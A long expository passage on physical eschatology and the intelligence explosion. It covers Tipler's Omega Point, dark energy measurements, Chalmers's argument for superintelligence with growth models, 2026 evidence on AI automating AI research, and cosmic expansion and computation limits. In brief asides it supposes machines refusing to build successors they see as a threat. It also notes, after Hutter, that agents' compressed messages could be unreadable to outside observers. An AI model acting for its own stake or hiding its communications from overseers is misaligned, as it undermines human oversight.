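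The cosmologists George Ellis and David Coule had pointed out the same conflict in a critical 1994 paper. The conflict means that at least one of the assumptions behind it must be wrong, but this need not be the assumption that horizons exist. Jacob Bekenstein proposed his bound for isolated bodies with weak gravity, conditions that a collapsing universe does not meet. In 1999 Raphael Bousso published a different bound, which is designed to work in a collapse as well and does not require horizons to disappear. Tipler regards Bekenstein's bound as basically the uncertainty principle expressed in terms of information, so for him giving it up would mean giving up quantum mechanics. He also argues that if we assume there are no horizons, the black-hole problem disappears and the argument no longer needs the bound, but this assumes what he set out to prove.

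Tipler brings in life only at the last step of the argument. A collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable if nobody steers it, and under the second law systems move towards more probable states, so he infers that somebody must be steering. This seems to be the weakest step. The second law describes what usually happens to systems that start in typical states, and it doesn't imply that agents will exist to bring about an otherwise improbable outcome. Even if the laws required an end without horizons, a suitable starting state could lead to one without any life to steer it, since Tipler holds that the laws are deterministic.

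Mutschler (1995), in *Frank Tipler's Physical Eschatology*, had noticed a similar problem in the earlier book. The final state depends on human action, so if people are free not to colonise space, nobody can calculate the outcome from physics. Tipler could answer that species that stay at home die with their stars, and that others will expand. This makes expansion likely for life in general, but a law of physics would have to rule out every exception.

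### Predictions and measurements

In 1989 Tipler listed four predictions:

- The universe is closed.
- Time ends in a single point.
- The number of possible particle states grows without limit at high energies, but no faster than the square of the energy. The 1994 book changes this to the cube.
- The wave function of the universe, its complete quantum description, is nowhere zero in the relevant domain.

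Nobody knows how to test the last three, and measurements cannot yet distinguish a slightly closed universe from a flat one. Tipler conceded in 1994 that his predictions up to then were not very strong or useful.

The book replaced the fourth prediction and added two more, this time with numbers:

| Quantity | Tipler's prediction | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Higgs boson | 220 ± 20 GeV | 125 GeV |
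| Mass of the top quark | 185 ± 20 GeV | about 173 GeV |
| Hubble constant (km/s per megaparsec) | at most 45 | 67 to 73, depending on method |
| Excess of density over a flat universe | above zero, below 1 part in 1,000 | zero, to within a few parts in 1,000 |
| Temperature variations in the background radiation | below 6 parts in 100,000 | about 1 part in 100,000 |
| Spectral index of early density variations | exactly 1 | about 0.97 |

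Tipler's prediction of the top quark's mass was a modest success. Experiments had already indirectly put the mass below 200 GeV, so much of the remaining range lay within his margin of error. The temperature variations also fit his prediction, but that was only an upper limit. The spectral index compares the strength of density variations on large and small scales, and a value of 1 means they are equally strong on all scales. The measured value is close to 1, but the difference is many times larger than the experimental error.

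The Higgs prediction was off by almost five times its stated margin, and the error matters to the theory. Molecules break apart as the universe heats up, so life has to move its information to another medium first. Tipler proposed storing it in waves that fill the whole universe. For this to work, light must circle the universe several times while the universe stays roughly the same size, so something has to slow the collapse. He thought shear could weaken the Higgs field enough for the repulsion of the cosmological constant to slow it. He also thought the chance of success was greatest if the Higgs boson was as heavy as theory allowed, but the real particle is much lighter. A defender can drop this mechanism, but life would then need another way to survive the heat.

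Tipler's prediction for the Hubble constant, today's expansion rate, was also wrong. In a universe of matter with almost exactly the flat density, a value of 45 implies an age of 14.5 billion years. The measured values would make such a universe between 9 and 10 billion years old, younger than its oldest stars. The real universe is older than that because it also contains dark energy, which is a worse problem for Tipler.

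### Acceleration and the annihilation of matter

The 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating threatened the theory, because constant dark energy would prevent the collapse and leave event horizons in place. Tipler accepts that in that case life would die out and his theory would be false. He points out that his book had predicted that a cosmological constant would cause acceleration during the collapse, though he had not realised that this could also happen during the expansion.

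His solution is that our descendants will switch the acceleration off. The Higgs field fills space with a huge negative energy, equivalent to 10^26 grams per cubic centimetre. Tipler supposes that a positive cosmological constant would cancel it exactly if the field were in its lowest-energy state. But he argues that the universe's excess of matter over antimatter keeps the field slightly above that state, so the cancellation is imperfect and the small remainder is dark energy.

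On this view, destroying the excess matter would stop the acceleration. Ordinary matter consists mainly of baryons, such as protons and neutrons. Tipler expects our descendants to turn them into energy by reversing the process that created them in the early universe. Our descendants would have a strong motive, because hydrogen fusion converts only 0.7 per cent of its fuel's mass into energy, while this process would convert all of it. Using matter as fuel to survive would also bring about the collapse they need.

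There is little to support this. The Standard Model of particle physics does allow baryons to disappear through a quantum process, but at ordinary temperatures the rate is suppressed by a factor of more than 10^150, and nobody has observed the process. The link between baryons and dark energy is also doubtful. The density of baryons falls to an eighth each time the universe doubles in size, while the density of dark energy has changed little as the universe has expanded.

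Even if the process worked, it would have to happen everywhere. Our descendants could reach only about 10 billion light-years in an accelerating universe, so Tipler concludes that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one in each region of that size. These civilisations could not coordinate, and each would have to destroy nearly all the matter around it. If one region remained uninhabited or its inhabitants refused, its matter would survive and the expansion there would keep accelerating.

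### Weakening dark energy and a possible crunch

Recent measurements suggest that the acceleration might end without any help. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. In March 2025 its team published results from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with measurements of the cosmic background radiation, the data favoured changing dark energy over constant dark energy at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, a discrepancy that large would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. Adding supernova data gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue used. Physicists normally require 5 sigma, or about one chance in 1.7 million, before they claim a discovery.

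The highest figure came from supernovae observed by the Dark Energy Survey (DES). In November 2025 DES researchers recalibrated those supernovae, and the combined preference for changing dark energy fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. In January 2026 DES published an analysis of galaxy positions and shapes from all six years of its observations, and changing dark energy fitted those data no better than a constant. The evidence is still interesting, but it has not kept getting stronger.

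It is also evidence about the past. The DESI team summarised dark energy with a formula for w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to today, and a constant dark energy has w = −1. One of the 2025 fits gives w₀ ≈ −0.75 and wₐ ≈ −0.86. The data don't justify extending the formula to a universe twice the present size, where w would be +0.11 and dark energy would no longer speed up the expansion.

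Even this extrapolation does not lead to a collapse, because the density of dark energy in the formula fades but never becomes negative. By the Friedmann equation, a flat universe can stop expanding only if its total energy density falls to zero, so some component must have negative energy density. A collapse therefore requires an extra assumption about what dark energy is.

Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye make such an assumption in a 2025 model. They combine a very light particle field, an axion, with a cosmological constant that may be negative. The axion drives the acceleration now, but later it fades and the negative constant pulls the universe back together. With the values that best fit the DES and DESI data, expansion stops in about 11 billion years and the universe ends in about 20 billion, at an age of about 33 billion years. But they acknowledge that quite different combinations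 of values fit almost equally well. In a 2022 model, Cosmin Andrei, Anna Ijjas and Paul Steinhardt found that contraction could begin within 100 million years without contradicting observations. Since models that fit the same past give such different futures, we cannot yet tell from the data how the universe will end.

A crunch would remove the most serious observational objection to Tipler's theory. It would provide a final singularity, rising temperatures and a growing supply of gravitational energy, without anyone having to annihilate baryons. But in Luu, Qiu and Tye's model, negative energy causes the collapse, which can happen even if the universe is flat and infinite. Life could not fill an infinite universe in a finite time, and by Seifert's theorem a universe that isn't closed has horizons.

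Even if the universe is slightly closed, this crunch would come too soon for Tipler's scenario. Present limits on curvature put the far side of the universe at least several hundred billion light-years away. In the 20 billion years before the crunch, light could travel only about 20 billion light-years on today's scale. Tipler assumed that the collapse would not begin for about 10^18 years, which would give life time to spread everywhere and take control.

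An axion would create a further difficulty because the chaos that Tipler wants life to exploit would disappear before the end. In 1973 Vladimir Belinski and Isaak Khalatnikov showed that a field of this general kind, once its kinetic energy dominates, ends the chaotic changes of direction in a collapse. The universe then shrinks steadily in every direction, and light completes only a finite number of circuits.

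## From human-level AI to superintelligence

Tipler's story spans about 10^18 years. The newest story begins in computer laboratories, and many of its supporters expect its first step, from human-level machines to superintelligence, within decades. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the argument for that step in 1965.

Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected such a machine by 2000 and thought it would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

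### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), restated Good's argument so that readers could see exactly where to disagree. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The premises are:

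1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters", which matters a great deal.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine that obeys physical laws, so engineers could in principle copy how it works. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. The premise looks much more likely now. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that the best systems of 2023 could complete only AI research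 tasks that take a person seconds. Today's best systems complete some that take experts hours or days, though they still fail at others.

The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI with a method they can improve. Human reproduction creates human-level minds, but parents can't refine it to produce geniuses. Copying a brain perfectly would have the same limitation. But with machine learning, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so they are built with the kind of method the premise requires.

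The third premise is the hardest to defend. Suppose that people, at level 100, can design a machine of level 110 at most. That machine is a better designer than people are, so by Good's reasoning it can design something above 110, but the reasoning doesn't establish how far above. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th machine exceeds 100 times the human level. If the gain halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no machine ever gets more than about 21 per cent above the human level. Chalmers therefore needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good assumes this without argument when he writes "unquestionably".

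Intelligence pluralists, who deny that one scale ranks all minds, might reject the argument before this point. Chalmers offers a version that works without that scale. It needs one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a second ability that we care about and that rises with the first. Anyone using this version must show that the two abilities are linked. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

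A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds:

- Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money.
- Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build the next system, or a desire to prevent it. Governments might ban the research. The machines themselves might also decline to build successors, because people designed them that way or because they see successors as a threat.

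Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle. His condition "absent defeaters" assumes that the builders want to continue, have the means and avoid disaster, so even if his argument succeeds, it does not show that intelligence is enough.

### What the exponent decides

A simple growth model shows what the proportionality thesis has to deliver:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here I is the level of intelligence, c sets the overall speed, and k says how strongly existing intelligence helps to produce more. If I starts at 1, the solution is I = e^(ct) when k = 1. For other values of k it is I^(1−k) = 1 + (1−k)ct. With c = 1 per year, the results are:

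| k | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 8.2 | infinite, at exactly 10 years |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 400 | infinite since year 2 |

When k is below 1, intelligence keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate. When k is 1, the percentage rate stays constant. When k is above 1, the rate rises, and intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date in the equation. Early data are a poor guide to which case applies. After one year, the curves for 0.9, 1 and 1.1 differ by only about a tenth, but in year ten the curve for 1.1 becomes infinite while the curve for 0.9 reaches about a thousand.

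The model breaks down at the infinity, since no machine built from finite matter and energy can be infinitely intelligent. We can fix this by multiplying the growth rate by (1 − I/K), a factor from the logistic equation, where K is the highest level of intelligence that the available resources allow. With k = 1.5 and K = 1,000,000, intelligence passes half of K about nine hours before the two-year mark and 99 per cent of K a day and a half after it. Growth now follows a very steep S-curve instead of reaching a singularity. Without K, the equation has no end state when k is above 1, so it cannot describe an attractor.

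The value of k also depends on the scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If models gain the same number of points each year, progress on that index is linear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the exponential of the index, which makes the same progress exponential. Neither scale is wrong, so a claim that intelligence is growing exponentially means little without a stated scale.

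### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest case against rapid growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his main arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that progress will slow to the pace of whatever part is hardest to improve, and that physical limits will eventually apply. He adds that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance in tasks such as chess has risen roughly in a straight line.

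Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to forecasting, argues that natural growth follows S-curves, and that people who predict a singularity have mistaken the first half of an S-curve for an endless exponential. He is right that the two look alike, but this also makes it hard to predict where growth will stop. The population from the opening section, which starts with 10 animals and has a growth rate of 0.5 per year, reaches 69 after four years if its surroundings can support 1,000 animals, and 74 if they can support a million. A thousandfold difference in the ceiling changes the count by about 6 per cent. Growth in intelligence could follow an S-curve and still produce superintelligence, if the curve levels off far above the human level.

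Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle, but replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while the average person designs nothing comparable. This shows that one step up in ability can matter enormously, but the argument needs a long series of steps, and the example doesn't show that later steps would matter as much as the first.

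A better reply is that ideas can become harder to find while the number of researchers grows even faster. Economists often write technological progress as

dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of the technology, R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. In ordinary industries, people supply R. If AI systems did all the research, R would grow in step with A. The equation would then become dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), which is the growth model with k = 1 + λ − β. So k exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β, even though ideas are getting harder to find. Thorstad's chip example shows that β is well above zero, but that alone doesn't settle whether λ is larger.

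Chan and colleagues use the ratio of the two, r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for the explosion to happen. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. These estimates of r come from limited historical data on human researchers, so they may not hold for machines.

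Software progress might also hit limits even if r is high. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that runs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power, cutting the improvable one's use to zero would only double the system's efficiency. They expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

### Speed, bounds and who would notice

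The speed explosion is closely related to the intelligence explosion. Ray Solomonoff described it in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave a short version in 1996. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and then take over the design work themselves. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite.

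For this to work, every part of the process must speed up. A computer that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for machines of ordinary speed to build a factory, or for a long experiment to finish. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If each new generation needed at least three months, there could be no more than four a year. At 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase would take 49 generations, or at least twelve years, however fast the machines could think. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay as separate from the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of progress.

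Hutter asks whether faster thinking is greater intelligence. He considers a society of software agents in a simulated world. If the computers running both the agents and their world double in speed, the agents notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If the computers' owners use the extra computing power to add agents instead, each individual is no cleverer than before. The society as a whole might be cleverer, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but he sees no clear link between a group's size and the quality of its decisions. We should expect more intelligent individuals only when each agent gets more computing power for its own decisions.

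Intelligence might also have an upper limit. Many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it more intelligently. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no computer can calculate it. Machines could likewise keep approaching AIXI's top score on Legg and Hutter's measure but never reach it, because no real computer can run AIXI.

Even if intelligence scores have an upper limit, small differences near that limit could have large consequences. Hutter describes a chess program whose score, I, rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. If we measure its intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, the value grows without limit as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more sensible, but adds that a tiny lead could decide a contest between near-perfect agents, just as a fraction of a second decides a race. He doubts that humans are already close to the maximum, although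 he can't rule it out.

People outside the simulated society might not recognise an explosion either. Hutter expects them to study recordings in slow motion and fall further behind. Efficient agents would also compress their messages, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. He concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from inside and outside. This seems too strong, because outsiders can judge results they couldn't have produced. A chess player who doesn't understand a program's moves still knows who won, and mathematicians can check a proof none of them could have found. Outsiders would lose track only if the machines stopped doing anything that affected them.

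### Whether AI research now feeds itself

Some of the people who run AI companies say the explosion has begun. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* also quotes Elon Musk, who says the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who places us in the "foothills" of the singularity.

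Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "singularity", a word the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought into use in 1983. Chalmers distinguishes three senses. In the loosest, a singularity is technological change so fast that nobody can predict the consequences. In the strictest, speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers uses the word for Good's explosion, in which machines design better machines generation after generation. Altman's claim is defensible in the loosest sense. But Axios points out that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure, so the process Good described isn't complete.

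Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Chan and colleagues collect several of Anthropic's figures, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) covers a report that OpenAI published in November 2026. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* summarises an outside assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities.

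| Measure | Change | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Success of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% to 46%, March to October 2026 | OpenAI |
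| Success on tasks that take 4 to 8 hours | 13% to 35%, same period | OpenAI |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve | 1.9 times the earlier rate, since October 2025 | METR, using confidential company data |

The figures for code and tasks show that AI now does a large share of the work, but they do not measure how much this speeds up research. OpenAI warns that part of its improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Its agents' success also varies widely by task, from 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run to only 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models.

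The ideas behind new AI models still come mainly from people. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's programming assistant. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after the assistant suggested a change.

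METR's assessment comes closer to measuring the feedback. METR attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance. It is uncertain about that figure but confident that extra computing power for training was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the key stages of training on its own. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives two reasons for caution. Anthropic commissioned the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it removed the evidence METR found most useful before publication, saying it might help competitors.

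Even if METR is right, faster progress doesn't show that k is above 1. With k = 0.5 in the growth model, intelligence gains 1.25 units in the first year and 5.75 in the tenth, so progress speeds up in absolute terms while the percentage growth rate falls. An intelligence explosion requires much stronger feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how strong the feedback is. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, without more people or computers, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. Over roughly the period between the two models, the benefit that Anthropic's engineers reported from AI rose from about nothing to a fourfold increase in productivity, or about 9 per cent per point.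 Reaching 15 per cent would have required a ninefold increase. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of the engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high.

The threshold is just as uncertain. They calculate it by assuming that r, the return on research effort, is 1. With the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to about 13 per cent at r = 1.2 and about 8 per cent at r = 1.9. At the top of that range, today's feedback would be enough if the engineers' estimate is right. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit per point to be rising, since better models have been more useful to researchers. Their calculation is evidence that the threshold has not been crossed, but it gives little reason for confidence about the next few years.

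Chan and colleagues also say that AI hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. Their paper matters partly because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that benefit when people believe AI is improving quickly, although in the paper they also ask governments to inspect and constrain those companies.

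The main disagreement now is over whether an intelligence explosion needs more computing power. Hutter thought one implausible with a fixed amount, even if the algorithms improved. Chan and colleagues think that better software alone might be enough. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. But companies also bought far more computers during those years, and researchers used them to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues concede that software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, and nobody has yet shown whether they must.

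Published experiments on self-improvement are much more modest. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a test in which a model edited the numbers that store what it has learned. The best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Good's explosion requires each improvement to build on earlier ones, but every session in this test began again from the original model. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found that some systems can improve how they improve themselves in limited settings, but that no study has established reliable acceleration.

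If the feedback does become strong enough, and stays strong for long enough, Chalmers's conclusion would be true, and the Earth would contain machines as far beyond the best human minds as those minds are beyond a mouse's. That alone would not show that intelligence will spread through the cosmos. An explosion driven by software could happen entirely inside existing data centres, without converting any more matter into computers. Someone would still have to want to leave the Earth, and would have to find the energy and materials to fill even the solar system.

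## From superintelligence to a cosmos filled with computation

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread beyond the Earth as the next stage of a process as old as the universe. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he divides that process by where information resides:

| Epoch | Where information resides |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | atomic structures |
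| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | neural patterns |
| 4. Technology | designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | technology that has absorbed the methods of biology |
| 6. The universe wakes up | matter and energy throughout the universe |

Each epoch uses the methods of the one before to produce the next. Brains, for example, invented computers. Kurzweil's singularity begins in the fifth epoch and spreads from the Earth in the sixth. He attributes the singularity to his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that evolution, including technological evolution, speeds up exponentially.

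Kurzweil explains exponential growth with lily pads that keep doubling in number. They cover less than 1 per cent of a lake, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. But the lily pads stop at the shore, and a civilisation expanding through space is limited by the speed of light. If it expands in every direction at that speed, then after 1,000 years it needs another 260 years to double its volume, and after a million years it needs another 260,000. Exponential growth requires a fixed doubling time, so the civilisation can't keep growing exponentially.

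The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev overlooked the limit set by the speed of light in 1964. He extrapolated that humanity would use the full energy output of a star by the year 5164 and of a galaxy by 7764, as the philosopher Clément Vidal reports in *Black Holes* (2010). Those dates are only 2,600 years apart, but the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. Kurzweil hopes that intelligence might find a way round the speed of light, though the ways he considers are highly speculative.

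The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described a similar future. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) expects robots to settle space and then compete by making better use of the matter they already hold. Physical activity gradually gives way to computation. In his later essay *The Senses Have No Future*, cyberspace expands faster than the frontier of robots and overtakes it.

Moravec estimates how much such a cosmos could store:

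- The solar system contains about 10^56 atoms. At 100 atoms per bit, they could store 10^54 bits.
- A human mind with a simulated body and surroundings needs about 10^18 bits, so a city of a million people needs 10^24.
- One solar system could therefore store 10^30 cities, and a galaxy of 10^11 stars could store 10^41.

The Sun holds 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass, so most of these cities would have to be made from the Sun's atoms. A civilisation that turned its star into memory would lose its main source of power.

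Kurzweil says that the world after the singularity will still be human, but Moravec doubts it. In the future he describes, programs buy memory and computing time with the products of their work, and those that produce too little shrink, disappear or merge with others. Simulating a human body takes a lot of memory and computing time, so uploaded people would have reason to discard it, then to replace their ways of thinking, until nothing human remained. In Moravec's story, this happens because of competition for scarce resources, not because of greater intelligence alone.

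### Six hours of sunlight

Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined how a civilisation could start to spread. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, consider technology that doesn't exist but that known physics allows. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and to automate any task. Their plan has four stages:

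1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. They mine the planet and turn its material into more solar collectors, which orbit the Sun in a Dyson swarm, named after Freeman Dyson.
3. Electromagnetic guns use the swarm's power to fire probes at every galaxy within reach.
4. Each probe coasts to its target, slows down with its own rocket, lands on an asteroid or planet and makes copies of itself. The copies then spread through that galaxy.

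The second stage depends on feedback, with existing collectors powering the production of more. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they receive, that a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material, and that half the material is usable. Each batch takes five years to process. On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors can produce about 670 more in five years. Six cycles are more than enough for a complete swarm, and they calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years. If each cycle produced only a tenth as much, the swarm would still be complete in under 50 years.

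The part of the probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams in their main design. They point out that an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still build an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a self-copying machine that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 with much more cautious assumptions.

The guns provide the launch speed, so the probes carry fuel only for slowing down:

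| | 50% of light speed | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of rocket | fission | fusion | antimatter |
| Launch mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Greatest distance, on today's scale (billion light-years) | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time for the swarm to collect the energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
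| Same, with 500-tonne replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title are the time needed to collect the energy. The journeys themselves would take billions of years.

The expansion of the universe limits how far probes can travel. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the observable universe contains about 170 billion bright galaxies, so even the fastest probes could reach only about 2.4 per cent of them. On these assumptions, a saturated cosmos would be a bubble of computation in a mostly untouched universe. The calculation assumes that dark energy stays constant, and the bubble could grow larger if it weakens.

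Armstrong and Sandberg consider the rockets and the dust between galaxies the weakest parts of the design. If the fission rocket were half as efficient as they assume, its launch mass would rise from about 31 tonnes to more than 9,000. Even then, the swarm could collect the required energy in about a week.

Dust is a more serious problem. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

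R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front, and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. Their estimate gives R ≈ 31 for the longest journeys, which they round up to 40. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, the exponent would be ten times larger and R would be about 700 trillion. Slower probes would have a better chance, because only larger and rarer grains could destroy them. Shielding might also help, but Armstrong and Sandberg left it out of the design.

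### How much matter could compute

Once the probes have arrived, physics limits what they can do with the matter they find. One limit is the kT ln 2 of energy per bit that Tipler used in his calculation. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that this is the minimum energy needed to erase information. To erase a bit, a computer resets a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. Two possible states become one, which lowers the memory's entropy, and that entropy has to go somewhere else. If it leaves as heat, the energy needed depends on the temperature of the surroundings. At 3 kelvin, slightly above the temperature of the background radiation, the minimum is 1.38 × 10^(−23) × 3 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^(−23) joules per bit. The Sun's total output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts could therefore power about 1.3 × 10^49 erasures per second.

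A swarm at Mercury's distance could not run at 3 kelvin, because it has to give off as much energy as it absorbs. A closed shell there would settle at about 630 kelvin, and each erasure would take 210 times as much energy. To radiate the Sun's output at 3 kelvin, the shell would need a radius of about half a light-year. Mercury doesn't contain enough atoms to cover a surface that large even one layer deep.

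Besides Landauer's limit on erasing information, computers face a limit on speed, which the physicist Seth Lloyd published in 2000. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/(πħ) distinct states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. To reach this limit, a one-kilogram computer would have to use all of its mass as energy. If its volume were one litre, it would be hotter than the centre of the Sun.

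If each of those operations erased a bit at 3 kelvin, that kilogram would need the power output of about 41 Suns, so a computer near Lloyd's limit would have to use almost entirely reversible steps, which erase nothing.

A "saturated" cosmos could therefore mean at least three things:

- Every atom stores data, as in Moravec's estimate.
- Every kilogram computes at Lloyd's maximum speed.
- Every available joule pays for as many erasures as possible.

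No civilisation could achieve all three with the same matter. Computing at Lloyd's speed would turn solid memory into hot radiation. Getting the most erasures from each joule requires a low temperature, and therefore enormous radiators or a colder universe. Nobody can say which arrangement is best, or what Kurzweil's "optimal" level of computation would be, without knowing what the computation is for. As with Tipler's Omega Point, the amount of computation is not a measure of intelligence, since even a hot gas performs a vast number of operations by Lloyd's count.

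### What expansion needs besides intelligence

A superintelligence would probably solve the engineering problems faster than people could, but it would still need four other things:

- Somebody has to want to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that one group is enough, and they mention space enthusiasts, religious groups and utilitarians who want to spread value through the universe. Other groups might want to escape from their rulers, or to survive a disaster at home.
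- The expanding group needs spare energy. With a complete swarm, this is the easiest condition to meet. If the group could use only a millionth of the swarm's power, it could still collect the energy for the most expensive launch in about 700 years. The harder part is getting permission to dismantle Mercury.
- The machines have to last. A probe must travel for up to billions of years, repair itself and then start a factory in a place nobody has visited. Voyager 1, the most distant probe so far, left the Earth in 1977.
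- Nobody must be able to stop them. A government could guard its launch sites, and an older civilisation might already occupy the target. But a group that escaped at close to light speed could get so far ahead that the expansion of the universe would prevent anyone from catching up.

Some of these motives would not lead to a cosmos filled with computation. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation might send probes everywhere just to stop rebels or rivals from taking the resources. These "police probes" could wait unnoticed for ever and leave the galaxies as they are. We therefore cannot infer from energy figures alone that a civilisation that chooses to reach a galaxy will also choose to turn it into computers.

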